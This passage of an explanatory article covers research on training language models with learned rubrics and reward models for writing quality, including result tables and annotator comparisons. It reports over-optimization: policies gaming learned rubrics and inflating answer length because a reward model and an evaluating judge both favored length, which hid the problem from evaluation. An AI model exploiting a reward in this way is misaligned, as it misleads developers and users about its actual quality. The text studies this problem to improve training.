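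A rubric found in this way could detect only whether a person wrote the text. The researchers told the revising model to avoid superficial clues, and they checked the paper rubrics on human writing of different quality. High-quality human sections scored an average of 1.39 points higher than GPT-5.6's, but low-quality ones scored only 0.37 points higher. The rubrics therefore seem to measure quality and not just human authorship.

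The team trained Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters on each type of text. GPT-5.6, which had not served as the judge in training, then applied the learned rubrics, on a scale where the human text scores 10:

| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of papers | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Continuing a story | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

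The comparison with other models favors Qwen, because only Qwen had trained on rubrics of this kind. Li and colleagues attribute the poor Wikipedia result partly to the judge used in training. The policy also received only a title and a section heading, so it had to supply the facts from memory, and a better rubric wouldn't give it those facts.

Learned rubrics can be over-optimized too. After one round of training on papers, the policy scored 11.0 on the first set of rubrics, above the human authors' score. But on a second set, designed to catch the policy's remaining faults, its score fell from 10.4 to 7.0. Another round of training on both sets reversed this drop.

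The story model's average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, a change its rubric did not account for. The human authors averaged 17. The researchers added a program that rewarded a story for resembling the author's text in sentence length, punctuation and similar features. This brought the average down to 20 words without lowering the rubric score. A program handled sentence length better than a judge did, as was also the case for counting syllables in verse.

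In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the trained model's paper sections to the untrained model's 16 times out of 18, and its stories 19 times out of 20. These results are unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers knew the subject of the paper sections well, because they were judging replacements for parts of their own papers. But they also knew what the rubrics rewarded and might have recognized it in the text. Independent readers have not yet confirmed the improvement.

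### Long answers that pleased a model judge

Li and colleagues set a target length for each text because models otherwise wrote sections two or three times as long as the originals and tended to score higher for it. A different team, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), showed in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* that a preference for length can badly mislead both training and evaluation. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer questions and follow instructions, each with a different reward.

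One reward came from a general-purpose reward model trained on preference pairs. Its scores rose strongly with length, and by step 60 the policy was filling the 1,024 tokens it was allowed. Another came from PrefBERT, a much smaller network that rates an answer by comparing it with a reference answer. GPT-4 and human annotators both rated the results from 1 to 5:

| Reward used in training | Average words | GPT-4's rating | Human rating |
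|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 194 | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| General reward model | 710 | 3.99 | 2.55 |
| PrefBERT | 258 | 3.98 | 3.36 |

GPT-4 rated the long answers well above the starting model's, while people rated them well below. GPT-4 had no part in the training and was instructed to consider conciseness. The policy had learned to write long answers because the reward model scored them higher, and GPT-4 apparently scored them higher for the same reason, their length, so evaluating with a different model didn't reveal the problem.

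The human annotators were four of the paper's authors, who had developed PrefBERT. They did not see the names of the models, but an answer of 710 words is easy to recognize. Their ratings may therefore exaggerate PrefBERT's advantage. Most of the texts were explanations and other practical answers, where readers have more reason to want brevity than in fiction.

A length limit would have prevented this failure, but other preferences shared by a reward model and a judge are harder to block in advance. For example, the untrained story model in the Meta experiments often used similes such as "the air hung over the table like a warm cloth". If a reward model and a judge both gave higher scores to stories with such similes, training could make the similes more common while both scores rose. The developer would find out only by having people read the stories.
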